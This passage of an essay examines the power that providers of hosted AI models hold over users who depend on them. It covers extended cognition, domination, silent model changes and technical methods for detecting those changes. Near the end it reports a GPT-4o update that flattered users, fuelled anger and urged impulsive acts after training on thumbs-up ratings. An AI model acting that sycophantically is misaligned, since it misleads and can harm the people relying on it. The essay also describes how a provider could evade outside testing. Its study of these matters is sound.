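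A different objection concerns the second premise. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock (2024) proposes that cognition normally stays within a person, but that advanced tools can draw certain mental states, processes and skills out of them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) raise a similar worry that students' own cognitive activity may diminish as AI substitutes for it.

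The caseworker whose unaided output fell from six letters a day to four fits Loock's description, but she wouldn't if she had learned from the drafts and gone up to eight. Substitution can't distinguish extraction from extension, though, because Otto's notebook also substitutes for something he has lost. A more promising difference is that Otto decides what goes into the notebook. The essay experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since outlining a position first seemed to protect people's reasoning. So whether a model extends or extracts a person's thinking may depend on how that person uses it.

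Even if extraction is the right description, the user may have a complaint against the provider, because it controls something she used to be able to do for herself, even though it hasn't altered her mind. Loock suggests that the ethical arguments for extended cognition can be reworked for extracted cognition.

### Trusting what someone else can rewrite

The strong argument may also be self-defeating. If Otto knows that the printer can replace any page, he ought to check what he reads. But if he checks it, he no longer endorses it automatically, so the notebook isn't part of his mind and replacing a page doesn't alter his mind. If he can safely trust the notebook, it must be because the printer leaves it alone, in which case he has no grounds for complaint.

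A defender can reply that automatic endorsement describes what Otto does, whether or not it is wise, and people do trust things they shouldn't. Clark and Chalmers also point out that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify a belief, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because providers routinely change their models under contracts that users have signed, and Inga has no such arrangement with a surgeon. Still, a user who has never thought about updates may trust a model completely, and the argument can apply to her when the provider changes the model.

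The reply works, but it protects the wrong people, because it gives a claim against the provider to someone who copies answers without reading them and not to someone who checks them. A provider could also escape the claim by printing a warning above every answer that the model may have changed since yesterday. As users learned to doubt the model, it would stop being part of their minds, and the provider could then alter it freely.

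Oliveira would add a further condition, "maintainability". The person must be able to keep re-evaluating an outside component for as long as she uses it, and to drop it if it stops being reliable, trustworthy or accessible. Oliveira is mainly concerned that an AI system might come to pursue goals that conflict with its user's. He calls for an off switch and advises against coupling with such systems until we understand them better. The condition is also relevant to providers, because a user can stop using a hosted model whenever she likes but can't inspect its configuration, and often she could detect a change only by testing its answers.

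Most hosted models would therefore fail the maintainability condition. But maintainability seems too strict a condition on what counts as part of a mind, because Inga can't inspect her memory either, and people believe their false memories. It makes more sense as advice about which tools to build one's thinking around. It also needn't conflict with automatic endorsement if the checks are occasional, just as a person can trust her watch all day and set it by the radio once a week.

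### Whether an update is an assault

Carter and Palermos give the fullest defense of the third premise. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties. If a device can be such a part, intentionally compromising it is plausibly an assault. They imagine a hacker whose malware disables two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. They think only the second owner has suffered something worse than damage to his property.

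One objection is that a laptop is easy to replace and its contents may be backed up. Carter and Palermos answer that, if this mattered, seriously injuring someone's natural limb would become mere property damage once bionic limbs worked as well as real ones. If there is an online backup, they say, the concern applies to the account that holds it, and companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users more than people have realized. They claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration, not that they have proved it.

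Ruiz Rivera's *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* uses their proposal to investigate whether extended cognition fits better with ethical and legal judgments about objects outside the body. The choice between assault and property damage is awkward to apply to users of hosted models, who subscribe to the model but own no part of it. Even ownership may not give full control. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* notes that technology companies keep a lot of control over the phones and laptops people use.

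Most updates to a hosted model are more like an operation without consent than an assault, since the provider doesn't intend to harm anyone. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without her consent during another operation wrongs her, even if she is healthier afterward.

Clowes and colleagues give an example that makes even this look too strong. Someone relies on an app for facts about women's basketball much as she would rely on her memory. The manufacturer then fixes a bug, which changes some of the answers she depends on from false to true. She would hardly object, and would have more reason to complain if the manufacturer had left the bug alone. Clowes and colleagues doubt that telling her about the fix in advance would make much difference, and they worry that the manufacturer would have to know who she was to reach her. That worry seems minor for a hosted model, because the provider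 could show the same notice to everyone who opens the app.

The basketball fix is harmless because the user and the manufacturer agree on what makes an answer correct. They may not agree on what makes advice about taking a job in Denver correct, just as nothing outside Otto settles whether an exhibition was dull. The third premise is more plausible for changes that affect how the model answers questions like these.

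It also faces a practical difficulty. If a million people have the same model as part of their minds, and each must consent to an update, one refusal blocks a change that all the others may want. Clowes and colleagues notice a similar conflict when another person is part of someone's extended mind, because the other person must be free to change her own beliefs. A provider could avoid the conflict by keeping the old version running for those who want it, though this would cost money.

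The strong argument is most convincing for a small group. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia or brain damage who use phones and online accounts in place of memory. If one of them keeps her notes with a chat service and the service rewrites them, her case closely resembles Otto's. The argument is much less convincing for someone who uses a model to improve her letters. Capriati (2026), in a review of Palermos's later book *Cyborg Rights*, warns that rethinking mental privacy and integrity in this way could lead to "undue assimilation". Whether the law should recognize a right to control one's own mental processes, often called cognitive liberty, is a separate question.

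### A claim based on dependence alone

Suppose a landlord turns off the elevator without telling a tenant who uses a wheelchair and lives on the ninth floor. He has wronged her whether or not the elevator counts as part of her body.

On a weaker argument, a person who depends on a hosted model has a claim on its provider whether or not the model is part of her mind. The provider can harm her by changing or withdrawing the model, and she often can't foresee or prevent this. Anyone who knowingly has that kind of power over another person ought to consider that person's interests when using it.

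Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that a person's agency depends on outside tools whether those tools are part of her cognitive processes or only influence them. One of their examples is a taxi driver who has learned to get around a city with a navigation app and would have almost no navigation skills without it. If an update makes the app send her down the wrong streets, her passengers will be late whether or not the app is part of her cognitive processes.

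People who choose to depend on something can still have a limited claim on whoever provides it. A novelist who can write only at a certain café table has no right to keep the café open, but if the owner knows about her and plans to close on Friday, he ought to tell her. He would owe her more if she stood to lose more or had nowhere else to write, and more still if he had encouraged her to rely on the table. A provider that sells its model as a tool for everyday work has encouraged reliance a lot.

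In ordinary cases, a claim of this kind supports giving users notice of updates and some time to adjust. It doesn't give them a veto, and a provider may have good reasons to override the claim, for instance when a model is giving dangerous medical advice and needs fixing at once. The claim also covers people whom the strong argument leaves out, such as the caseworker. She may read every draft critically and write as well as she ever did, but if the model stops working tomorrow, she will have fifteen letters to write and time for only six.

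## What control over a hosted model consists of

The landlord in the last example had only one power over his tenant, which was to stop the elevator. A provider has several powers over the people who depend on its model, some of which it shares with other companies and with governments. Control here means the ability to decide, without the user's agreement, how the model does the thinking she delegates to it. A decision counts even if she would have agreed to it or never learns of it.

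### Five powers

Over the caseworker who writes appeal letters, a provider has the power to:

- change the model, so that June's letters argue differently from May's
- withdraw it, so that she gets no letters at all
- restrict what it discusses, for example by making it decline to criticize a named landlord
- shape what it suggests, for example by making it recommend a settlement more often than a hearing
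- keep the record of what she and her tenants have told it

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that one party controls another's choice to the extent that it can hinder that choice at will. The controlling party might remove an option, replace it with a more burdensome one, or misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates these with a bicycle. Running over the bicycle removes the option of riding it, knifing a tire means the owner can ride only after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option.

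Withdrawing a model or restricting its topics removes options. Changing the model often replaces one option with another under the same name. OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's Extended reasoning by mistake in January 2026, but it could have done the same on purpose. A provider that shapes the model's suggestions can misrepresent an option, for instance by making a hearing sound riskier than it is. Keeping the record doesn't hinder anything by itself, but it can help the provider use its other powers more precisely. If the provider knows which cases worry the caseworker most, it can steer her more effectively on them.

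### Influence, authority and ownership

The nurse's sister tells her that Denver is a lonely city for newcomers, and she turns the job down. The sister influences the decision but can't make it for her, since the nurse is free to ignore her or ask someone else. A provider that shapes a model's suggestions also influences the nurse. It controls the model's advice, but she still decides what to make of it.

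Authority is a recognized right to decide. The nurse's hospital has the authority to forbid staff to ask chatbots about patients, but it has little control if staff use their own phones. Someone who broke into a provider's systems and rewrote the system prompt would have control without authority.

A person can also own part of the company behind a model without controlling the model. A retired teacher with Alphabet shares in her savings, for example, owns a small part of Gemini's developer but can't change Gemini's system prompt.

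### Who else has a hand on the switch

The caseworker may never deal with the provider directly. Say she uses a small software firm's letter-writing app, which sends her text to a hosted model through an API. Her charity's office manager administers the accounts, and the provider rents its servers from a data center company. Each of them operates under some state's laws.

The software firm writes instructions that the caseworker doesn't see, may keep its own log, and can switch to a cheaper model overnight. But the firm also depends on the model provider. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also build, buy and invest in apps, so they compete with startups that pay them for access. They want to bar providers from throttling these competitors through unjust differences in price,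 speed or quality. If a provider gave the letter-writing app slower service, the caseworker would probably just think the app had become slow.

Her employer can close her account, and on some business plans it can turn features off or inspect conversations. The owner of the data center can stop supplying computing power, though it can't easily change the wording of a letter. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that whoever controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete at all. The state can order any of the others to block a subject, shut down a service or hand over records, as far as its law permits.

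Any one of these five parties can cut off the caseworker's access without the others' consent, so dividing control among them doesn't protect her access. If each had an independent 2% chance of cutting her off in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Restrictions also accumulate, because she can discuss only what every party allows. Dividing control helps her more against hidden changes to the model's suggestions, because a software firm with thousands of customers has the means and the motive to test the model's letters, and she probably doesn't.

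### Private rules, from social media to chat

*The politics of 'platforms'* (Gillespie, 2010) examines why companies such as YouTube called themselves platforms. The word suggests a raised, level surface open to everyone. It let YouTube offer ordinary users a place to speak and advertisers a place to sell, while seeking limited liability for what users said. Gillespie thinks the word arguably misrepresents how such companies shape public discussion. "Assistant", a common word for a hosted model, has a similar problem. An assistant normally takes orders from the person they help, but ChatGPT puts OpenAI's rules ahead of its user's instructions.

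*Internet governance by social media platforms* (DeNardis and Hackl, 2015) examines how social media companies themselves govern, through technical design as well as written policies, whereas most earlier writing on governance and social media had concerned what governments should do about the companies. A company makes a decision about its users' rights when it requires real names or prevents other firms' software from connecting to its own. The provider of a hosted model also makes such a decision when it sets how much of an earlier conversation the model can draw on.

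The most detailed account of private rule-making is *The New Governors* by the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2018), which uses interviews, archived materials and internal documents to show how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderated speech. The companies had long lists of rules, trained people to apply them, and revised them under pressure from governments, the press and outside groups. Klonick found that this resembled a legal system and that the companies had economic reasons to respect their users' expectations. But they gave powerful users special treatment and offered ordinary users no proper system of appeal. In July 2016, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook and returned a few hours later with a warning label. The company blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no further details.

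Private rules and opaque enforcement also apply to hosted models. A user who meets a refusal often can't tell which rule she broke, or whether the refusal was a malfunction. Other people could see that the Castile video had disappeared, and newspapers reported it, but other users can't see her chat. If a provider made its model less willing to criticize landlords, tenants would have to compare their conversations to find out, and any differences might be due to chance.

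The other difference is that a provider's own system produces the words, whereas Facebook could delete or hide posts that its users had written. Klonick places social media companies between the state and speakers. A provider is in that position and in the speaker's place as well. Section 230, the American law that Klonick discusses, gives companies broad immunity for what their users post. The rationale for that immunity fits less well when the company's software wrote the text.

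### The doorkeeper

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, compared free choice to having open doors. A person is free if nobody has shut any of them, including those she doesn't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he never does, she gets through only because he lets her. Pettit calls this standby control and holds that it makes her unfree. Roman writers likewise considered a slave with a kindly master unfree. Pettit extends the point to an employee whose employer may fire her at will.

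On this republican view, freedom is the absence of domination, and a person can be dominated without anyone interfering with her. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI and concludes that it already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. For hosted models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A party that can interfere in a person's choices at will, with nothing outside itself to check it, dominates her even if it never interferes.
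2. A provider can interfere at will in the choices of people who depend on its model.
3. Nothing outside the provider adequately checks this power.

The provider therefore dominates those people. In Pettit's theory, a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even when it is justified or welcome, so this is less damning than it sounds. A provider that blocks instructions for making nerve gas controls its users' choices, and nearly everyone would want it to. The republican objection is that the provider could later block something else, and its users couldn't stop it.

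Withdrawing a model looks like interference with users who are dependent in the sense defined earlier, and much less so with everyone else, even though the provider never had to offer it. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013) quotes an earlier definition by Pettit, on which interference must worsen someone's situation of choice relative to a baseline that depends on context. A user who loses only a convenience goes back to where she was. But a caseworker whose own skill has faded, or who has taken on two colleagues' cases, is worse off than if she had never started using the model. Misrepresentation counts as interference without this baseline. A provider that slants the advice about Denver interferes with the nurse's choice even if she had never used a model before.

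### Whether good intentions are enough

Republican political theorists argue that a provider can dominate users even if its employees want its models to help them, as many presumably do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Frank Lovett deny that self-restraint by the powerful even reduces domination. Intentions can change, and a provider can get a new chief executive or owner.

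Critics object that this view counts too much as domination. A large man could overpower most of his neighbors, and a caregiver could push a patient down the stairs instead of helping him up. If the mere ability to do harm were domination, almost everyone would be dominated all the time, and it would be hard to see why anyone should complain about it. Some feminist philosophers therefore hold that a caregiver dominates a patient only if she abuses her power. Republicans can respond that domination depends on whether she could abuse it without penalty. Where assault is illegal, a caregiver can still push a patient, but she risks punishment.

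Dorothea Gädeke seeks a narrower definition of domination in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019). A mugger has power over a victim for a few minutes because of where they happen to meet, while a slaver's power rested on laws and customs that gave the enslaved no standing. A provider's power, unlike the mugger's, is built into the service and supported by contracts, but users of chat apps don't have an inferior status in society as the enslaved did. On Gädeke's account, "domination" therefore only partly fits providers.

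The nurse has good reason to prefer a provider with good intentions, because they make harm less likely. But she can't tell from those intentions what would happen if they lapsed, so she also needs an outside check on the provider.

### Leaving, complaining and reading the contract

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organization's performance deteriorates, people have two basic responses, leaving (which he called exit) and complaining (which he called voice). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) applies this distinction to users of hosted models. Competition checks a provider mainly through exit, and reputation mainly through voice.

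The case for exit goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers doesn't depend absolutely on any one of them. Taylor argues that republicans should therefore welcome competitive markets as much as they welcome the rule of law. Workers are at the mercy of an employer with no competitors, as was nearly true of the Anaconda Copper Mining Company in Butte, Montana, but a bad employer loses its workers when they have many others to choose from. Likewise, the caseworker's provider has little power over her if she can switch to another good model the same day.

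But Smith's tradesman resembles the provider, which has over a billion customers and doesn't depend on any one of them. The caseworker gets her letters from one supplier. She is safe only if she can turn to others, and Ramzanali and Wheeler name just three dominant builders of models. When a market has only a few firms, they can also behave alike. Taylor gives the example of hospital nurses, whose wages are often similar across a city because its few hospitals practice what they call "wage standardization". Providers could restrict the same subjects without colluding, since they face similar legal risks and bad press.

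Open-weight models give customers more choice. But Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech finding that closed models capture about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings attributes this to lock-in. Some customers may think the closed models are better, in which case the figures are weaker evidence of lock-in.

Tech Policy Press' *How AI reverses the political logic of the internet* notes that leaving a provider was easier on the early internet because even powerful companies relied on shared protocols they didn't own. Someone who changes email providers can still write to the same people, but someone who leaves a hosted model gets a different model and has to bear the expense and effort of switching.

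User protest has had one clear success. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from that month to March 2026. Users wanted continued access, but they also objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, and the routing of sensitive conversations to other models became part of the dispute. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 on about two weeks' notice. The protest had kept the model available for about six more months, but it hadn't given users a say in the final decision.

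A contract could protect a user who can neither leave nor make herself heard. Lovett argues that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when the powerful wrote them for their own benefit, because the weaker party at least knows what to expect. Most terms of service provide little of even this protection. In *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor examined the terms of fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms and found that all of them gave the owners broad, unfettered discretion. Suzor notes that, unlike constitutions, the terms rarely limit the powers they grant. Hosted models are a different business, but a contract that lets the provider alter the service as it sees fit has the same weakness. A promise to keep a pinned version unchanged is better because it limits one of the provider's powers in advance, though it is hard to check whether the provider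 keeps it.

Users can check a provider, then, when they notice what it has done, have a comparable model to move to at a bearable cost, and are numerous or visible enough for it to care. How well this works depends on the power in question. The table gives a rough judgment for an ordinary user:

| Power | Does she notice? | Does leaving help? | Does complaining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Sometimes | Yes, if another model suits her work | If many others notice too |
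| Withdraw it | Always | Yes, if another model suits her work | Sometimes, as with GPT-4o in 2025 |
| Restrict topics | Usually, if it refuses outright | Not if other providers do the same | Less so for unpopular topics |
| Shape suggestions | Rarely | She sees no reason to leave | She doesn't know to complain |
| Keep the record | Rarely | Only for future conversations | If someone exposes a misuse |

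The premise that nothing adequately checks providers is too strong when a provider withdraws a model, because withdrawal is public and annoys many people at once. The premise is much more plausible when a provider shapes a model's suggestions, because users who don't notice the shaping have no reason to leave or complain about it.

### Doctors, banks and search engines

Many people will find these concerns exaggerated, because they already depend on specialists whose work they can't check. Doctors, banks and search companies have versions of the same powers, and few patients or depositors think of themselves as dominated. A doctor can change a patient's treatment, refuse a request, steer her toward surgery, keep a file on her or stop practicing. A bank can close a customer's account and block a payment, and it has a record of almost everything she buys. A search company can reorder its results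 without users' consent.

Specialists need discretion to do their jobs. A surgeon who needed the patient's agreement for every stitch would do worse work, and much the same is true of a provider that had to ask every user before fixing a model. People also normally come to depend on useful technology. Autonomy quotes David Chalmers, who writes that people would be at a loss without books, computers, cars and furnaces, but that these have mostly made them better off.

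A defender of hosted models can also argue that the models reduce dependence. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can get some help with her appeal, and a patient can question a diagnosis before she accepts it. Without a provider to depend on, people who can't reach or afford a professional may have nobody to ask.

*Autonomy* replies to Chalmers that Google, unlike roads and books, is a private company that profits continuously from people's use of it. But publishers and carmakers profit too. A more important difference is that Google can change its service while people rely on it, whereas a publisher can't revise a book already on someone's shelf. *Autonomy* also compares Google to a private gas company, which can cut off a household's heat but can't control what the family talks about.

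The comparison with doctors and banks is a good argument that dependence isn't wrong in itself, but a weaker one for leaving AI providers unchecked. Doctors need licenses and patients can sue them, while regulators supervise banks and governments insure many of their deposits. These checks are part of why people can depend on doctors and banks without much worry, and Pettit's theory would support similar checks on AI providers.

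Search engines are a closer match to hosted models, since nobody licenses them to give advice and they change constantly. They have traditionally shown pages by other people, which a user can compare, whereas a model usually writes a single answer. That difference is shrinking as search engines put AI-written answers above their links and chat apps add links to their answers.

A bigger difference between a hosted model and a doctor is scale. The doctors in a city trained at different schools and disagree about back pain, so a patient with a bad doctor can find a better one. When a provider changes its model's advice about back pain, including to correct a mistake, the new advice can reach everyone who asks that day.

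## Changes to a model without notice

A patient who asks a model about her back pain might ask again a week later and get different advice. The provider may have changed the model, or the same model may have produced a different answer by chance. She can't tell which from one answer, and what else she can find out depends on how the provider handled any change.

A provider may announce a change beforehand, as OpenAI did two weeks before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant to make it "much more fun to talk to". Paying users got the new version on the day of the announcement and free users got it the next day, according to Hall's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*, so free users who read the news had one day's warning.

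Providers announce some changes after making them. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's reasoning time in January 2026, partly on purpose, because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It recorded this cut, and a further one on February 3, in a log entry dated February 4.

A silent change is one that users don't hear about when it happens, even if the provider discloses it later. Providers never announce some of these changes, but outsiders can detect many of them by testing the model. Testers will miss a change if its effect is too small, if it affects too few answers, or if the provider has tuned the new version to match the old one on the questions they usually ask. Ristea and Mavroudis describe such deliberate concealment as a threat but give no example, and outsiders wouldn't know about a case that succeeded.

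### Why one name covers many configurations

Most reasons for changing a model are ordinary. A provider may need to block a wording that gets around a safety rule, or write a new system prompt for a new feature. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider might switch to a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, or send some traffic to a smaller model at busy times. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, switched automatically between versions based on the complexity of each question, which let the company process requests more efficiently. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the switcher had broken.

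Providers do not intend every change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On three occasions in the same year, rogue employees or bad updates exposed users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to altered system prompts.

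A hosted model's name usually stays the same when the model changes, because the name directs requests to a service. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. It recorded the change in a public log, but a developer who didn't read the log would have kept requesting the old model and getting the new one.

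A model name can also cover several configurations at once. A provider testing two versions of the weights, with three system prompts for different countries and two types of server, has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations under one name.

### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis give a precise definition of what such names lack. Let i be a name, such as "gpt-4o", and let c be one occasion on which someone uses it. Write r(i; c) for the configuration that the name leads to on that occasion. Then, for a set of occasions C:

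stable(r, i, C) holds if there is one configuration s such that r(i; c) = s for every c in C.

A name has referential stability if it refers to the same system for everyone who uses it within the stated times, places and groups of users. A model name may refer to a single system for users in Ohio during one afternoon, but to more than one over a year. Software engineers can give a file a stable name by using a hash, a code computed from the file's contents, so that a changed file has a different name.

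A claim about a model is "bound", in their terms, if the model name it uses refers to the same configuration on every occasion the claim is meant to cover. Suppose a housing charity tests a model in May, finds that its letters cite the law correctly, and tells its caseworkers to trust it. The advice is bound only if the caseworkers get the same configuration when they use the model in June. An unbound claim may still be true of the tested system, but nobody can reliably get back to that system to check.

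They tested this property with 69,600 observations of system_fingerprint, an identifier that OpenAI attaches to some API answers. About twice a day from March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent the same request 100 times under each of six model names, always from the same account and internet address. Even the steadiest name, the pinned gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in 18.8% of its answers. The undated gpt-4.1 returned 223 fingerprints.

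They held their own side constant, so a changed fingerprint shows that something differed on OpenAI's side. They didn't analyze the answers, which may not have changed. They count a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint field covers. The result therefore shows that the field is useless as a fixed reference, but not that the models' behavior was drifting.

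The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of those seen under the dated name, as one would expect if the undated name pointed to that version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other name. So the fingerprints seem to distinguish versions, but each version has dozens of them, which may mostly reflect different servers and serving software.

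In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked models' output rather than fingerprints. They monitored 19 of OpenAI's endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's API) for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. One of the models was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which later returned 129 fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the studies cover different months and the monitoring ignored small shifts, but they suggest that a pinned version behaves more steadily than its fingerprints imply. OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer API, so developers can't rely on it for long.

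### How outsiders detect a change

Without a reliable version label, an outsider has to judge from the output whether a model has changed. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that accuracy, formatting and safety behavior had shifted substantially over several months. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were explicitly different versions, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behavior, not that a pinned version drifted. Cost can also keep people from repeating such tests. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

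A model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it, so a tester needs to know whether today's answers differ from last week's by more than chance. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this with 800 very short requests per check:

1. They send a fixed set of prompts many times each and convert every answer into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two answers can be measured.
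2. A few hours later they do the same again.
3. For each prompt, they take twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, then subtract the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If answers differ by 0.30 on average within each batch and by 0.36 across batches, the result is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. If nothing has changed, it should be close to zero.
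4. They add up the results for all prompts, then shuffle the old and new answers together at random many times and recalculate. If shuffled batches almost never differ as much as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.
5. They combine the evidence from successive checks before declaring a change, because someone who tests every few hours will otherwise get frequent false alarms.

In tests on self-hosted models, with one thing changed at a time, the next check detected a switch to a different model, a new version, different serving software or a quantized copy. A slight reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks words, took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025 the method also detected a real change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

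Someone who has a trusted copy of the model can use a rank-based test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 100 ordinary prompts to the provider and got 100 answers to each from their own copy. They scored every answer by where its words ranked in the copy's list of likely next words. For each prompt, they then ranked the provider's score among the copy's 100 scores. These ranks should be spread evenly if the two models are the same, so if they bunch together, the provider is probably running a different model.

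Zhu, Ye and colleagues also simulated a provider that substitutes another model for only some of its answers. Averaged over all possible shares of substituted answers, the test detected a hidden prompt that disabled safety rules 86 to 90% of the time and coarse (4-bit) quantization 39 to 64% of the time. It detected finer (8-bit) quantization at most 13% of the time, and for two of the three models the rate was about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The test also works only for open-weight models, because it needs a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside OpenAI has for GPT-5.

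The cheapest method looks at a single token. Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest candidates along with the answer, and these reveal much more than the word the software happened to pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They average the readings for each candidate token in two periods, giving a₁ and a₂, and then calculate

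S = the average of |a₁ − a₂| over all the candidate tokens.

Shuffling the readings shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. An arbitrary prompt is enough because most ways of modifying a model change all of its weights, so even its response to "x" shifts a little.

Checking one model every hour with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers and $332 for an algebra test. On 290 altered copies of small open-weight models, this method ranked a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of further training.

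Researchers tested 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, so most of these cases remain unconfirmed.

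Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. For the rest, they look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. If the model gives the two words scores a and b, and the temperature is T, it picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)), which is 50% in a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, raising a by 0.01 increases this to more than 99.99%, so a word that appeared half the time now appears almost every time. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. In tests on altered models, the method ranked changed models above unchanged ones about 90% of the time. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, including Together AI's swap.

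None of these methods can identify what changed. A new server or a new set of values can each produce a positive result, so the tester has to investigate further. A provider that wants to hide a change can also recognize test questions and send them to the original model, or substitute a cheaper model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when one answer in five came from a quantized copy, a test that compared the text of answers did no better than chance. All of this research covers APIs. Chat apps normally give users no probabilities, and they add stored memory and routing, so their users, who have the least control over the configuration, are also the hardest to protect by testing.

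### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation is a cryptographic proof of what is running on a machine. The provider loads the model and its software into a sealed part of the processor that others can't read or alter. The hardware produces a signed report containing a hash of what the provider loaded. It also ties the report to a key that signs the model's answers. The user's software can compare this hash with one that an auditor has approved, without seeing the weights. If the provider changes anything inside the sealed part, the report changes.

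The protection doesn't slow the model down much. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a single graphics processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced text about 3% more slowly. A single user waited 71 milliseconds for the first word with the protection and 65 without it.

The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the proof covers only what the provider puts inside the sealed area. She also needs someone to tell her what an approved hash means, since it shows that the system is the one an auditor examined, not that its advice is good. The larger obstacle is that only the provider can set up attestation, whereas outsiders can test a model without permission. Ristea and Mavroudis note that using attestation at large scale would need key-management systems that AI companies don't yet have. A regulator or a large customer therefore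 seems more likely to bring it about than individual users.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. In its release note on April 25, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. The new version turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

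The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the added measure and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

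Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

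OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. But a fuller notice on April 25 couldn't have warned users about the flattery, because OpenAI hadn't recognized it. OpenAI also gave no notice of the first change that helped users, which it made to the system prompt late on a Sunday night.

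### The model that users hadn't chosen

OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It said it would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

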